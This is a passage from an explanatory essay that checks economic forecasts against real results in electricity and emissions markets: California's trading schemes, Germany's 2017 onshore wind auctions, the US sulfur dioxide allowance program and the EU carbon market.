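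No one could have made these calculations in advance, because Bushnell and colleagues used actual demand and set each hour's demand curve to pass through the observed price and output. But a forecaster could have known about the commitments, since most dated from the restructuring. Borenstein and Bushnell could safely leave contracts out of their model of California, but a model without contracts would have failed badly in PJM.

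### Trading schemes outside the models

The firms in these models choose how much electricity to produce, but real firms could also exploit the rules for selling it. California capped the price of power bought within the state, but the cap did not always apply to imports. Late in 2000, some generators sold their output to traders at the border, who sold it back to California for more than the cap. Puller calls this "megawatt laundering".

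In *Trading Inefficiencies in California's Electricity Markets*, Borenstein, Bushnell and colleagues (2001) studied the price differences that opened up between the state's markets from May 2000. They conclude that traders failed to close these gaps partly because a buyer was trying to use its size to push prices down, and partly because the rules were changing so quickly. The price cap rose to $750 in October 1999, then fell to $500 in July 2000 and $250 in August, so a simulation of any one set of rules would soon have been out of date.

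## Germany's first onshore wind auctions in 2017

In 2017 Germany began auctioning support for onshore wind farms. Two economists who simulated the auctions warned that small bidders would struggle, but their model left out a clause that gave small local companies privileges. Companies using the clause, many of them run by professional developers, won over 90% of the awards that year.

### The auctions and their special rules

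Before 2017, the government set the support rate. Wind farms sold their electricity on the market and received a premium that raised their income to a guaranteed rate per kilowatt-hour (kWh). From 2017, most new wind farms had to bid for their rate, which would apply for 20 years. The Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, ranked the bids from lowest to highest and accepted them until it had filled the capacity on offer. Nobody could bid more than 7 cents per kWh. Bidders stated the rate they wanted for a standard site, and a correction factor raised the payment at less windy sites.

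The government wanted to protect local investors because large bidders had won most of the capacity in earlier solar auctions, as Tews (2018) explains in *The Crash of a Policy Pilot to Legally Define Community Energy*. The law therefore created a category for citizens' energy companies. Each company needed at least ten individual members, none with more than 10% of the votes, and local residents had to hold at least 51% of the votes. Each could bid for up to six turbines totaling no more than 18 MW.

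| | Ordinary bidders | Citizens' energy companies |
|---|---|---|
| Construction permit | Required before bidding | Required only after winning |
| Time to build | 30 months | 54 months |
| Bond per kilowatt of capacity | €30 | €15, then another €15 after winning |
| Support rate | Their own bid | The highest accepted bid |

The first two privileges were worth more together than separately. A permit can take over a year to obtain and covers a particular type of turbine. A company without a permit could base its bid on a more efficient turbine that it expected manufacturers to sell in a few years, and it had two extra years to wait for that turbine.

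### A simulation without the clause

*Putting renewable energy auctions into action* (Anatolitis and Welisch, 2017) used an agent-based model to find out whether pay-as-bid or uniform pricing would make wind power cheaper to support. Economists had debated the same choice for electricity trading in England and Wales.

The model starts with 100 project developers, 60 citizens' energy companies and 14 financial investors. Each has one project, which costs between 6.4 and 7.0 cents per kWh. The auctioneer buys 800 MW in each of 14 rounds, and the whole series runs 50 times.

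Under uniform pricing, the lowest rejected bid sets the price for everyone. An agent with a single project then does best to bid exactly what the project costs. Under pay-as-bid, it has to weigh a higher profit against a lower chance of winning. An agent that loses can try again later, so it chooses its bids to maximize

expected profit = chance of winning now × (bid − cost) + discount factor × chance of losing now × expected profit from later rounds

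The discount factor is 0.95 for developers, 0.9 for investors and 0.6 for citizens' companies, which are least able to wait. Agents learn by using the number of bidders, the number of winners and the average bid in the previous round to estimate their chances. Winning also makes an agent's next project about 0.7% cheaper on average. Developers and investors return with a new project in the next round, while citizens' companies that have won sit out for one to two years.

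Prices fell over the 14 rounds under both rules. They averaged 6.40 cents under pay-as-bid and 6.47 cents under uniform pricing. Pay-as-bid prices stayed between 6.0 and 6.6 cents. Anatolitis and Welisch estimated that pay-as-bid would save €253 million over 20 years, or 2.4% of total support.

In the simulation, about 16 citizens' companies won in the first pay-as-bid round, but the average over all rounds was about 6, compared with 23 developers and 6 investors. Part of this decline follows directly from the assumption that winning citizens' companies do not bid in later rounds. Six citizens' companies of average size would supply about 8% of the capacity bought, although citizens' companies as a group start with 18% of the capacity offered. Anatolitis and Welisch concluded that smaller bidders would have difficulties under either pricing rule unless policy helped them in other ways.

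The article describes all four privileges, but the model includes none of them. Of these omissions, Anatolitis and Welisch discuss only the pricing privilege. They accept that it would "certainly influence the bidding behavior", but say that including it would dilute a general comparison of the two pricing rules.

The journal received the article on 7 February 2017, and bids for the first auction were due on 2 May. The revised version, dated 24 July, came two months after the regulator announced the result and includes that result in a footnote. The prediction of falling prices and the warning about small bidders therefore probably predate the auction, although the published article doesn't show which figures changed in revision.

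### Three rounds of falling prices

Citizens' energy companies won 65 of the 70 awards in the first auction, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of first auction for onshore wind installations* (2017). About 95% of the citizens' energy companies that bid had no permit. *Kurzbericht zur Akteursstruktur der Ausschreibung für Windenergie an Land vom Mai 2017* (Weiler, Weber and colleagues, 2019) and its companion reports on the August and November auctions, all written for the German Environment Agency, trace who was behind the bids.

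| | May | August | November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity awarded | 807 MW | 1,013 MW | 1,000 MW |
| Highest accepted bid per kWh | 5.78 cents | 4.29 cents | 3.82 cents |
| Share of capacity won by citizens' energy companies | 96% | 95% | 99% |
| Share won by local companies open to small investors | 10% | 2% | None |
| Winners with a professional developer in charge | Nearly half | Over three-quarters | About 60% |

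The figures for developers are approximate, and the one for May covers only limited partnerships, which won 90% of the capacity.

Prices fell, as the model had predicted, but were far too low for the model to explain. The highest accepted bid in May was below the lowest cost of any simulated project. An agent that started at 6.4 cents and won 13 rounds in a row would typically still have had a cost of about 5.8 cents. Some of the error came from the cost estimates. Clean Energy Wire's *High hopes and concerns over onshore wind power auctions* puts the actual cost of onshore wind power then at 5.6 cents. That would account for most of the gap in May, but not for a price of 3.82 cents in November.

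*Auctions for all?* (Lundberg, 2019) suggests that the pricing rule, uncertain technology costs and strong competition together may have encouraged bidders to bid too low. A citizens' company could bid low to be sure of winning and expect someone else's higher bid to set its price. When most bidders did this, the highest accepted bid fell too.

The auctions could not test the model's main result, the comparison of pricing rules. They were officially pay-as-bid, but nearly all the winners were citizens' companies, which were paid the highest accepted bid rather than their own.

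Small local investors struggled, as Anatolitis and Welisch had warned, but largely because developers were using the privileges meant for them. The warning looks wrong if small bidders are identified by the legal definition of a citizens' energy company, but Lundberg found that the projects of winning citizens' companies were on average twice the size of the other winners'. Weiler and colleagues used a stricter definition, counting only local companies that offered the public a stake for less than €5,000. In May, these companies won about 37% of the capacity they bid for, almost the same as bidders overall. In August they won 11%, against 35% for all bidders, and in November they won nothing.

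### How developers became citizens' companies

UKA, one of Germany's largest wind developers, won nothing with its ordinary bids in the May auction. Its managing partner later said in an interview that the company had been forced to copy the developers who had won. In the August auction, companies connected with UKA won about two-thirds of the capacity.

The Federal Court of Justice described how such companies worked in *Ausschreibungsverfahren für Windenergieanlagen* (2020), a case about 37 companies that were tied to a single developer and had together won 660 MW in August. One of the developer's employees founded each company with a firm that acted as managing partner. At least nine other people joined before the auction, each liable for €100. The companies won an average of 17.8 MW, just below the legal limit of 18 MW.

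Local residents had most of the votes but little control, because the managing partner could admit new members and raise capital without asking them. Most other decisions had to be unanimous, so the developer's employee could block any of them.

Whether this was legal remained unclear for years. The regulator checked the winners of the first auction and found no evidence of violations. Tews concluded in 2018 that the companies connected with developers met every legal requirement. UKA argued that most citizens' groups could not take part successfully without its help. In February 2020, the court ruled that companies with this structure did not qualify, because residents held a majority but had no real influence. It sent the case back to a lower court to establish the facts. The losing bidder that had sued could still obtain an award, but under the law the developer kept its awards.

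### Few projects built, and new rules

Many of the winning projects never went ahead. Batz and Müsgens found in *Evaluating the German Onshore Wind Auction Programme* that developers had built only 46% of the capacity awarded in the first ten auctions, mainly because citizens' companies did not complete their projects. The rate was presumably lower for the three auctions of 2017, which these companies dominated. Batz and Müsgens blame trouble getting permits, bids below cost and the chance to bid again at a higher price.

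The incentive to give up an old award and bid again was strong. By September 2019, the average winning bid had risen to 6.20 cents per kWh (Bundesnetzagentur, 2019). A company that had won at 3.82 cents and could win again at 6.20 cents would gain 2.38 cents per kWh. With 1,600 hours of full output a year, the figure Anatolitis and Welisch use, the gain is about €38 a year per kilowatt of capacity. The first year's gain would exceed the bond of €30 per kilowatt that the company lost by giving up the old award.

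In July 2017, parliament responded to the first result by suspending the permit exemption and the longer building time for the first two auctions of 2018. A second law in June 2018 continued the suspension. Industry associations had asked for the change to start with the November 2017 auction, according to the Lower Saxony economics ministry's *Positionspapier Branchendialog Windenergie*. Because the suspension started later, citizens' companies without permits won nearly all of another 1,000 MW in November.

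The regulator also had to override the rule for the maximum bid. From the fourth auction on, the law set the maximum at 8% above the average of the highest accepted bids in the previous three auctions. After the 2017 results, this formula gave 5.0 cents, which was less than the cost of wind power, so the regulator set the maximum at 6.3 cents. Anatolitis and Welisch had built the original formula into their model.

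The average price rose to 4.73 cents in February 2018 and to 5.73 cents in the next auction, which attracted bids for only 604 of the 670 MW on offer, Windtech International reports. In the model, prices fall through all 14 rounds. The increase also suggests that the permit exemption and longer building time had mattered more than the pricing privilege, because citizens' companies were still paid the highest accepted bid in 2018. This evidence is imperfect because competition also weakened.

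### Models of British and solar auctions

Another of Welisch's models comes closer to what went wrong in Germany. *The importance of penalties and pre-qualifications* simulates Britain's 2014 auction of support for renewable energy, in which winners faced no effective penalty for failing to build. In the model, wind and solar companies bid for contracts starting in different years. They bid their true costs if there is a penalty, but otherwise they bid at the low end of what their project might cost and drop out if the price turns out not to cover the actual cost.

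Without a penalty, about one winner dropped out per contract year, a loss of 23 MW, or roughly 3% to 4% of the capacity on offer. Prices were no lower overall than with a penalty, so the weak entry conditions brought no benefit to offset the lost capacity.

Welisch wrote the paper after the 2014 British auction and used the auction's results to set the size of the simulated projects, so it does not count as a prior prediction for Britain. The simulated dropouts also depend on the assumption that bidders who face no penalty bid too low. A German official could have learned from the model that bids without permits were a risk, but not how large the problem would be. The simulated dropout rate is far below Germany's, and simulated prices do not collapse. The model includes neither developers who copy a successful legal structure nor bids based on future turbines.

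In *Uncovering bidder behaviour in the German PV auction pilot*, Welisch and Kreiss compared a simulation with the real solar auctions that preceded the wind auctions. Actual prices started higher than the simulated ones and fell faster, but by the second year the two were almost equal. Welisch and Kreiss suggest that bidders had expected little competition at first and then adjusted.

This fit was made afterwards, using the actual market structure and fall in technology costs. But it shows that this kind of model can come close to real auction prices when the simulated bidders resemble the real ones.

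### Was it reasonable to leave the clause out?

The omission was defensible for the question Anatolitis and Welisch asked, because two pricing rules are easier to compare when they apply equally to all bidders. They also disclosed the simplification, and in their warning about small bidders they allowed that policy might help those bidders.

The omission is harder to defend in a study of German policy. Anatolitis and Welisch say they modeled the German design "as precisely as possible", and they draw lessons for policymakers. By the time they revised the article, they knew that citizens' companies had won 96% of the capacity in May. They give this figure in the footnote but do not consider in their conclusions what it means for the model.

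It is unclear whether anyone could have foreseen the result. Tews says it went against all expectations. The consulting firm Övermöhle claims in a 2017 press release that it had publicly predicted the outcome in November 2016. This claim is weak evidence because the firm made it after the event to promote its services, but it suggests that a careful reader of the law might have seen the problem.

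To predict the result, the model would have had to let developers set up citizens' companies, as well as include the four privileges. Its simulated developers can only learn what price to bid. Real developers needed just ten people and a small amount of money to set up a citizens' company. The simulated citizens' companies initially offer about 630 MW per round, too little to fill an 800 MW auction. Real ones offered about 1,520 MW in May and 2,460 MW in August, as more developers adopted the structure.

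## The US market in sulfur dioxide allowances

In 1993 the electricity industry's research institute forecast that the right to emit a ton of sulfur dioxide would cost $273 in 1995. The price averaged $129 that year and fell to about $70 in early 1996, partly because companies had acted on the forecasts. Forecasts of companies' spending were much more accurate than forecasts of the price. Government officials nevertheless soon cited the low price as proof that pollution rules cost far less than industry predicts.

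Coal-fired power stations emit sulfur dioxide, which causes acid rain. In 1990 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to cut power companies' emissions to about half their 1980 level. Each year the government gave the companies a fixed number of free allowances, each of which permitted one ton of emissions. A company could sell unused allowances or save ("bank") them for later years, but it could not borrow allowances from future years.

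Phase I ran from 1995 to 1999 and covered 263 generating units at 110 plants, the highest emitters according to GAO, the congressional audit office. Phase II began in 2000, extended the program to nearly all fossil-fuel units, and issued less than half as many allowances for the same amount of fuel. Companies could comply by burning lower-sulfur coal, installing scrubbers to remove sulfur dioxide from exhaust gas, or buying allowances.

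### What the forecasters expected

The main forecasts came from cost-minimizing models in which each plant could cut emissions mainly by installing scrubbers or burning cleaner coal. In these models, the allowance price equals the cost of cutting the last ton, because a company that could cut a ton for less would do so and sell the allowance.

The long-run forecasts in the table come from a list in *Cost Savings, Market Performance, and Economic Benefits* (Burtraw 1998). EPRI is the Electric Power Research Institute, the industry's research body, and ICF is a consulting firm that worked for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which ran the program. All figures are in 1995 dollars.

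| Forecast | Allowance price in 1995 | Yearly cost in 2010 | Allowance price in 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICF for EPA, 1990 | – | $1.9–5.5 billion | $579–760 |
| EPRI, 1993 | $273 | $2.4–3.3 billion | $520 |
| GAO, 1994 | – | $2.2–3.3 billion | – |
| ICF for EPA, 1995 | – | $2.3 billion | $532 |
| EPRI, 1995 | – | $1.4–2.9 billion | $543 |
| Burtraw and three colleagues, 1998 | – | $1.0 billion | $291 |
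| Later figure | $129 | About $1.5 billion | Never tested |

The actual price comes from *Explaining low sulfur dioxide allowance prices* (Montero and Ellerman, 1998). The later cost figure is an extrapolation in *Lessons from Phase 2 Compliance with the U.S. Acid Rain Program* (Ellerman, 2003). Ellerman started from a cost of about $750 million a year in early Phase I, when companies were cutting about 4 million tons, and added the cost of the further cuts they would need to make under the full Phase II cap.

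Other institutions also expected a high price. Chen (2018), in *Slow Focus*, compares eight institutions' forecasts of the average price from 1995 to 1999 with the actual price, and all eight were too high. The forecasters included the Sierra Club, an environmental group, as well as large coal-burning utilities, so the error is hard to blame on industry lobbying.

The forecasts of Phase I costs were much better. Ellerman compares the cost per ton, which allows for differences in how many tons each forecaster expected companies to cut. The actual cost per ton in 1995 was 3% to 15% above the forecasts that assumed companies would trade freely, and 20% to 35% below those that assumed little trading.

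EPRI's forecast of scrubbers was also nearly right. It included every scrubber that companies installed for Phase I, on 27 units, plus one planned for Baldwin that was never built. But a scrubber takes two to three years to contract and build, so companies had already committed to most of them when EPRI published its forecast in August 1993.

### Cheap coal and early commitments

Montero and Ellerman attribute the gap between the predicted and actual price mainly to an error about coal. After the government deregulated railroads, freight rates fell during the 1980s, and low-sulfur coal from the Powder River Basin in Wyoming became cheap enough for Midwestern power stations, which had been burning local high-sulfur coal. Emissions from the 263 Phase I units fell by almost 20% between 1985 and 1993, although they burned as much fuel as before. EPRI therefore overestimated emissions without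 the program by about 1.9 million tons a year, and overestimated how much companies would have to cut.

Companies also expected allowance prices to be higher than they were, and many could not undo the decisions they had based on those expectations. The scrubbers built for the program cost an average of $267 per ton removed in 1995, including construction. That looked reasonable to a company that expected allowances to cost nearly $300. Once a scrubber was in place, running it cost only about $65 per ton, so its owner kept using it when allowances cost $100. Some companies had also signed long-term contracts for low-sulfur coal at fixed prices.

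Suppose power companies expect that they will need to cut emissions by 10 tons, and can do so with scrubbers or by switching to lower-sulfur coal. With either method, the last ton costs $50 times the number of tons cut that way. The cheapest plan is to cut 5 tons with each, and the allowance price is 5 × $50, or $250. After the companies build their scrubbers, cheap western coal reduces by 2 tons the emissions that would have occurred without the program, so they need to cut only 8.

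If the companies could start again, they would cut 4 tons with each method, and the price would be $200. But the scrubbers are already built and cheap to run, so they still remove 5 tons. That leaves only 3 tons for coal switching, and the price falls to 3 × $50, or $150. The wrong forecast of emissions lowers the price by $50, and the irreversible investment lowers it by another $50. The companies paid up to $250 a ton for their scrubbers, so the allowance price is a poor guide to what they spent.

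Montero and Ellerman did a similar calculation for the real market. They started with EPRI's forecast and corrected its assumptions one at a time.

| Correction, added to those above it | Simulated price in 1995 | Simulated bank at the end of Phase I |
|---|---|---|
| None (EPRI's assumptions) | $273 | 8.2 million allowances |
| Cheap western coal | $173 | 9.3 million |
| Units that joined voluntarily, and extra allowances | $163 | 11.3 million |
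| Heavier use of units with scrubbers | $151 | 11.7 million |
| Irreversible commitments | $106 | 14.5 million |
| Actual | $129 ($105 on average in 1995–96) | 11.65 million |

Western coal accounts for 60% of the fall in the simulated price and irreversibility for 27%. The other two corrections are for factors that earlier studies had overlooked. The first is a clause in the law that let companies bring other units into Phase I early, and 182 units joined this way in 1995. Companies had most reason to enter units whose emissions had already fallen, because these units received allowances based on their past emissions and had some left over. The second is that companies ran their units with scrubbers more than before, since these had become cheap to run compared with units that needed an allowance for every ton. The voluntary clause proved popular, like the overlooked clause on citizens'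 energy companies in Germany, but it lowered the simulated price by only about $10.

Montero and Ellerman made this fit after the price was known. They acknowledge that it doesn't account for the price's low of $70 in 1996 or its near doubling between late 1997 and mid-1998. The correction for coal is convincing, however, because it rests on measured emissions. The models' error was similar to the one in California, where Borenstein and Bushnell predicted the firms' behavior fairly accurately but used fuel costs that were out of date by 2000.

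### Could forecasters have known?

Some of the evidence was available before EPRI published its forecast. The shift to western coal had started before the 1990 law, and EPA's first allowance auction, held in March 1993, five months before the forecast, produced a price of $131. Many people at first took the low price as a sign that the market was failing, and economists pointed to flaws in the auction's design. Hahn and May (1994), in *The behavior of the allowance market*, concluded that actual and predicted prices were converging. Over the next two years, the price fell by about half.

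Chen's work suggests that utilities were slow to learn how the market worked. Because a utility's price expectations can't be observed directly, Chen estimated them from its choices between 1995 and 2003. A utility that expects a higher price later will save more allowances now, burn cleaner coal and invest more in cutting emissions. The published version, *Identifying Beliefs in Continuous-Action Dynamic Models* (Chen 2025), concludes that utilities underestimated how much the price would move and responded too slowly to changes in the market. This raised the average utility's compliance cost by an amount equal to 11.2% of its profits. In the 2018 version, small utilities' expectations were less accurate than those of large ones. The cost-minimizing models leave out this kind of learning because they assume that every company finds the cheapest way to comply.

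### Banking

Forecasters expected companies to bank allowances in Phase I because allowances would be scarcer in Phase II, but they disagreed about how many. Ellerman and Montero's *The Temporal Efficiency of SO2 Emissions Trading* lists predictions of 2 million from GAO in 1994, between 5 and 10 million from EPRI in 1993, and 15 million from a consulting firm in 1995. Companies banked 11.65 million, or 30% of the allowances issued in Phase I.

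Whether companies banked too many allowances depends on the return they should expect from holding them. If the price is expected to rise faster than the return on similar investments, companies should bank more, which raises today's price and lowers the later one. Banking is efficient when the price is expected to rise at the same rate as that return. If the return is 4% a year, an allowance that costs $100 in 1995 should cost about $122 in 2000.

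Ellerman and Montero simulated efficient banking with a real return of 4% and emissions that would have grown by 0.65% a year without the program. The simulated bank closely followed the actual one through 1999. Under other plausible assumptions, it would have reached between 9.5 and 13.5 million allowances by the end of Phase I. This result surprised Ellerman and Montero, who had thought companies were banking too much.

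Ellerman and Montero had changed their minds, partly about the rate of return. Allowance prices did not move with the stock market, so under standard finance theory a company should compare allowances with safe government bonds. Most utilities probably used the higher rate that they applied to power stations. EPRI had used 6%, and at about that rate companies appear to have banked too many allowances. Using the lower bond rate, Ellerman and Montero conclude that companies banked about the right number, though not necessarily by the right calculation.

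The size of the bank also weakens the earlier explanation of the low price. In the 1998 simulation, irreversible commitments raised the bank from 11.7 million to 14.5 million allowances because companies kept making unnecessary emissions cuts. The actual bank of 11.65 million almost exactly matches the simulation without those commitments. The match is partly luck, since it depends on the 6% return used in the simulation. A lower return would have made the simulated bank larger, but it would also have made the simulation with irreversible commitments even less accurate.

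Ellerman and Montero concluded that companies could undo more of their plans than people had assumed. If emissions without the program had been 20% lower than in their main case, the 1995 price would have halved from $107 to $54. As long as companies could cancel the cuts they no longer needed, they would have banked almost the same number of allowances that year, 2.15 million instead of 2.09 million. Coal switching, the easiest response to reverse, increased by about half between 1995 and 2000 as prices recovered. Scrubbers, which could not be undone, probably lowered the price, but perhaps by less than the $45 in the 1998 calculation.

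Ellerman and Montero tested only the total number of allowances banked, which can be about right even if the wrong companies cut emissions. In *Dynamic Incentives and Permit Market Equilibrium in Cap-and-Trade Regulation*, Toyama (2023) estimated a model in which trading itself has a cost, such as the effort of finding a buyer. For the median company, this cost was about $32 for one more allowance, when allowances cost $100 to $200. Without such costs, companies would have saved another $814 million from 1995 to 2003 and banked more allowances in Phase I. Being able to bank Phase I allowances for use in Phase II saved them $325 million.

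### How much did trading save?

Economists had recommended trading because it lets the companies that can cut emissions most cheaply make most of the cuts. They usually measure the savings against a uniform standard, under which every unit must meet the same emission rate.

Allowance trading may not have saved money at first compared with a uniform standard. In the 1998 study in the table of forecasts, Burtraw and three colleagues estimated that companies spent $832 million on compliance in 1995, when they could have complied for as little as $552 million. They estimated that a uniform standard would have cost $802 million. Ellerman thinks $832 million is too high because the scrubbers were cheaper to run than the study assumed, but his own figure of about $750 million is still well above the $552 million minimum. Burtraw reports that many utilities made the required cuts within their own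 company instead of using the market.

Economists expected much larger savings in Phase II. Burtraw's group predicted $784 million a year, and a book by Ellerman and four colleagues predicted $1.92 billion. In *The impact of trading on the costs and benefits*, Chan, Chupp and colleagues (2017) later modeled how companies decided whether to install scrubbers and where to buy coal for 761 coal-fired units, fitting the model to the choices observed in 2002. They estimated that trading saved about $200 million that year compared with a simulated uniform standard with the same total emissions. This was roughly a quarter of the lower prediction and a tenth of the higher one.

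This comparison is somewhat unfair because the predictions were for a later period, when companies would have used up their banked allowances. In 2002, the 761 units emitted 40% more than their allowances for that year and covered the excess with banked and purchased allowances. Trading saves less when the limit on emissions is looser. The estimate also ignores the benefit of being able to delay cuts, so Chan and colleagues call it a lower bound.

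But part of the gap was a real forecasting error. Burtraw's group had assumed that companies would build no more scrubbers after 1995. Chan and colleagues found that the number of older coal units with scrubbers rose by 50% between 1995 and 2002. (Ellerman, who counts only scrubbers added to existing units because of the program, gives an increase from 27 to 30 by 2001.)

One possible reason is that state regulators let utilities earn a return on money spent on scrubbers and pass their costs on to customers. *The Market for Sulfur Dioxide Allowances* (Chan, Chupp and colleagues, 2015), an earlier version of the study, put the savings at $250 million to $300 million and attributed part of the shortfall to companies that did not choose the cheapest option. But it found no significant difference between units under state price regulation and those owned by independent companies or public bodies,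 so state regulation is not an adequate explanation on its own.

### The price spike of 2005

The allowance price stayed mostly below $200 until late 2003, when EPA proposed the Clean Air Interstate Rule. The rule, which became final in March 2005, required power companies in the eastern United States to cut sulfur dioxide by more than 70% from 2003 levels. Companies could use pre-2010 allowances at full value to comply with the new rule, so every banked allowance became more valuable. According to EPA's *Allowance Markets Assessment* (2009), the market had essentially become a market for the new rule.

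EPA's model predicted an allowance price of $736 in 2010, but the price had already reached about $700 by the end of 2004 and about $1,600 a year later. Hurricanes Katrina and Rita had hit the Gulf Coast in August and September 2005, and traders feared a shortage of natural gas. Companies that might have switched from coal to gas were now willing to pay more for allowances so they could keep burning coal. New scrubbers would take two or three years to build, and cautious utilities held on to their allowances. There was no immediate shortage of allowances, since companies still had 6.2 million banked at the end of 2005. The price fell below $1,000 after gas became cheaper and some holders started to sell.

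None of the original forecasts included the Clean Air Interstate Rule, which was much stricter than the 1990 law, so the price spike is not evidence against them. Nobody can test the forecasts for 2010, because companies were planning for different limits well before then. A court later struck down the rule, and EPA replaced it with another.

### Did the program cost a tenth of what people predicted?

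In 1997 EPA head Carol Browner testified that industry had predicted a price of about $1,500 for allowances that were by then selling for less than $100. Another official, Katie McGinty, said at the White House that the country had cut acid rain emissions for less than a tenth of the predicted price. Both officials were arguing for new rules on air quality and climate change, and Public Utilities Fortnightly (1998) quotes their statements.

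Smith, Platt and Ellerman (1998), in *The cost of reducing utility SO2 emissions*, object to comparing cost forecasts with allowance prices, which measure different things. Early estimates of the cost of the full program ranged from $225 to $500 per ton, and companies spent about $200 per ton in Phase I. The allowance price was lower because there was a temporary surplus of allowances, and in a surplus the price does not reflect money already spent on scrubbers. Montero and Ellerman likewise say that the most exaggerated claims come from misreading the old forecasts and confusing prices with costs.

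The $1,500 figure was roughly in line with at least one early estimate. Burtraw cites a 1990 study by Elman and colleagues that put the cost of cutting the last ton at $742 to $1,032 if trading worked perfectly and $1,935 if it did not. But ICF's forecast from the same year, which was based on a design closer to the final law, was $579 to $760. Some comparisons also used estimates for bills that Congress never passed, such as a 1983 bill that would have required scrubbers at the 50 dirtiest plants, at an estimated cost of $7.9 billion to $11.5 billion a year.

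ICF's forecast was for 2010, and an allowance that will be worth $600 in 2010 is worth much less in 1997. Burtraw assumed a return of 8% a year, so the 1997 price should be about a third of the 2010 price. ICF's forecast therefore implies a 1997 price of roughly $190 to $250. Allowances cost $100 to $110 for most of that year, about half the implied price.

Burtraw also concludes that the full program would cost almost 50% less than the information available to legislators in 1990 indicated. Trading explains only part of the difference. According to Ellerman, Burtraw's group found that the cost of cutting another ton of emissions at a typical unit had fallen by about half since the mid-1980s. Changes in coal prices caused 80% of that fall and better technology the rest. Burtraw argues that the program still helped, because it left companies free to use the cheap coal and made mines, railroads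 and scrubber manufacturers compete for their business. A law requiring scrubbers would have prevented much of this choice and competition.

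## The European Union's carbon market

In January 2005 the European Union began to limit carbon dioxide emissions from about 12,000 power stations, refineries, steelworks and other plants. As in the US sulfur dioxide market, companies need a tradable allowance for every ton they emit. Economists predicted fairly accurately how power companies would respond to the price of an allowance, but forecasts of the price itself were often far off.

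Sijm, Bakker and colleagues (2005), in *CO2 price dynamics*, a study for the Dutch economics ministry, use a formula that keeps the two questions apart:

rise in electricity price = allowance price × emissions per MWh × pass-through rate

The pass-through rate is the share of the allowance cost that ends up in the price of electricity. If an allowance to emit one ton costs €10, generating a megawatt-hour of electricity emits 0.8 tons, and the pass-through rate is 50%, the price of electricity rises by €4 per megawatt-hour.

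### Would companies charge for free allowances?

At first, governments gave power companies most of their allowances for free. Economists argued that the companies would charge customers for them anyway, because a company that uses an allowance gives up the chance to sell it. *CO2 cost pass-through and windfall profits in the power sector* (Sijm, Neuhoff and Chen, 2006) cites versions of this argument from 2002 and 2003, before the market opened. When an allowance costs €20, a typical coal-fired station uses €17 worth of allowances per MWh and a gas-fired one uses €9.60 worth.

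Even if every company adds this cost to its bids in full, the electricity price may rise by less. Suppose both coal and gas stations must run to meet demand, so the more expensive of the two sets the price. Based on typical costs from the 2005 study, a MWh without allowances costs €17.90 from coal and €27.20 from gas, so the price is €27.20. With allowances at €20, coal costs €36.30 and gas €35.40. Coal now sets the price, which has risen by €9.10. The coal station's allowances cost €18.40, so the pass-through rate is about 50%.

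Sijm and colleagues estimated such effects for whole countries using COMPETES, a game-theoretic model of the power companies in Belgium, France, Germany and the Netherlands. The model has twelve levels of demand, from summer nights to the busiest winter hours. It can assume either that all the companies take the price as given or that the large ones behave as in a Cournot model. The table shows simulated prices per MWh, assuming that a 10% price rise reduces demand by about 2%.

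| Country | Competitive price without allowances | Rise with allowances at €20 | Cournot price without allowances | Rise with allowances at €20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | €28.20 | €14.70 | €43.00 | €13.50 |
| Netherlands | €42.50 | €8.60 | €71.80 | €8.90 |
| Belgium | €37.10 | €9.90 | €79.10 | €6.00 |
| France | €18.60 | €1.80 | €59.30 | €1.30 |

The increase is largest in Germany, where coal usually sets the price, and smallest in France, where nuclear power often does. Changing the assumption about behavior has a large effect on the price itself, which more than triples in France, but a much smaller effect on the increase. In most scenarios, the pass-through rate is between 60% and 80%.

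The Cournot results depend on the shape of the demand curve, as they did in California. COMPETES uses straight-line demand curves, under which companies with market power pass on less of a cost than competitive ones would. Sijm and colleagues point out that with a constant demand elasticity they would pass on more.

The COMPETES model could not show whether companies would charge for free allowances, because the modelers assumed that they would. They based this assumption on economic theory and on mid-2005 interviews in which Dutch power producers said that they treated free allowances as a cost. The study is dated September 2005, nine months after the market opened, so its simulated price increases were not a prior prediction, although economists had argued before the market opened that companies would charge for free allowances.

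### What power companies did

Sijm and colleagues also estimated actual pass-through rates from the prices at which companies were trading electricity for delivery in 2006. They subtracted fuel costs from these prices and measured how closely the remainder followed the cost of allowances.

| Market | January to July 2005 | All of 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, peak hours | 72% | 117% |
| Germany, off-peak | 42% | 60% |
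| Netherlands, peak hours | 40% | 78% |
| Netherlands, off-peak | 53% | 80% |

Three of the four figures for the full year are within the simulated range of 60% to 80%. But the method assumes that only fuel and allowance costs changed the price of electricity, and electricity prices kept rising in late 2005 while allowance prices were stable. The German figure of 117% probably includes the effect of expensive gas, which raised prices in some peak hours.

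The increase in pass-through over the year may also mean that companies needed time to adjust. In January, German spot prices did not yet reflect the full cost of allowances. In September, companies became more cautious for a while during a public debate about whether they should charge for allowances they had received for free.

Evidence from Spain is more reliable. *Pass-through of Emissions Costs in Electricity Markets* (Fabra and Reguant, 2013) uses the bids for every power station in the daily electricity auction from January 2004 to February 2006. Fabra and Reguant could therefore identify which station set the price in each hour and how much carbon it emitted. On average, companies passed on more than 80% of their carbon costs, and about 100% at peak times. The rate was lower when demand was low, probably because shutting down and restarting a station is expensive, so companies bid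 less to keep it running.

Fabra and Reguant also tested whether the bids included the full market price of an allowance. They found no significant departure from that price, even though the allowance market was new and the Spanish companies traded little in it. Spain wasn't among the four countries in COMPETES, so the result supports the model's main assumption but does not test its numerical predictions.

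Companies in most other industries pass on a much smaller share of a change in costs. Fabra and Reguant cite studies of imported goods in which the share is usually below 50%, and only 5% for beer. They attribute the difference to how electricity is sold. Customers hardly reduce their use when the price rises, and allowances raise costs for all fossil-fuel generators at once, so electricity companies have little reason to change their profit margins. These companies also bid every day, and the Spanish ones changed their bids on about 80% of days.

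Power companies profited from charging customers for allowances they had received free. In COMPETES, assuming competitive companies and fixed demand, allowances at €20 raise the companies' combined profits from €13.9 billion to €27.5 billion a year. Free allowances account for €7.7 billion of the increase. The other €5.9 billion would remain even if companies had to buy every allowance, because nuclear stations and other low-carbon plants benefit from the higher electricity price. In a Cournot case where demand responds to the price, companies that had to buy their allowances would lose about €0.5 billion. Whether the industry needs free allowances to avoid a loss therefore depends on the assumptions about behavior and demand. Sijm and colleagues describe their profit figures as a guide to the order of magnitude.

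Since 2013, power companies have generally had to buy their allowances at auction. A senior British official had warned that auctions would make energy more expensive. Fabra and Reguant expected little effect on electricity prices in the short run, because power companies were already charging customers for the allowances they received for free.

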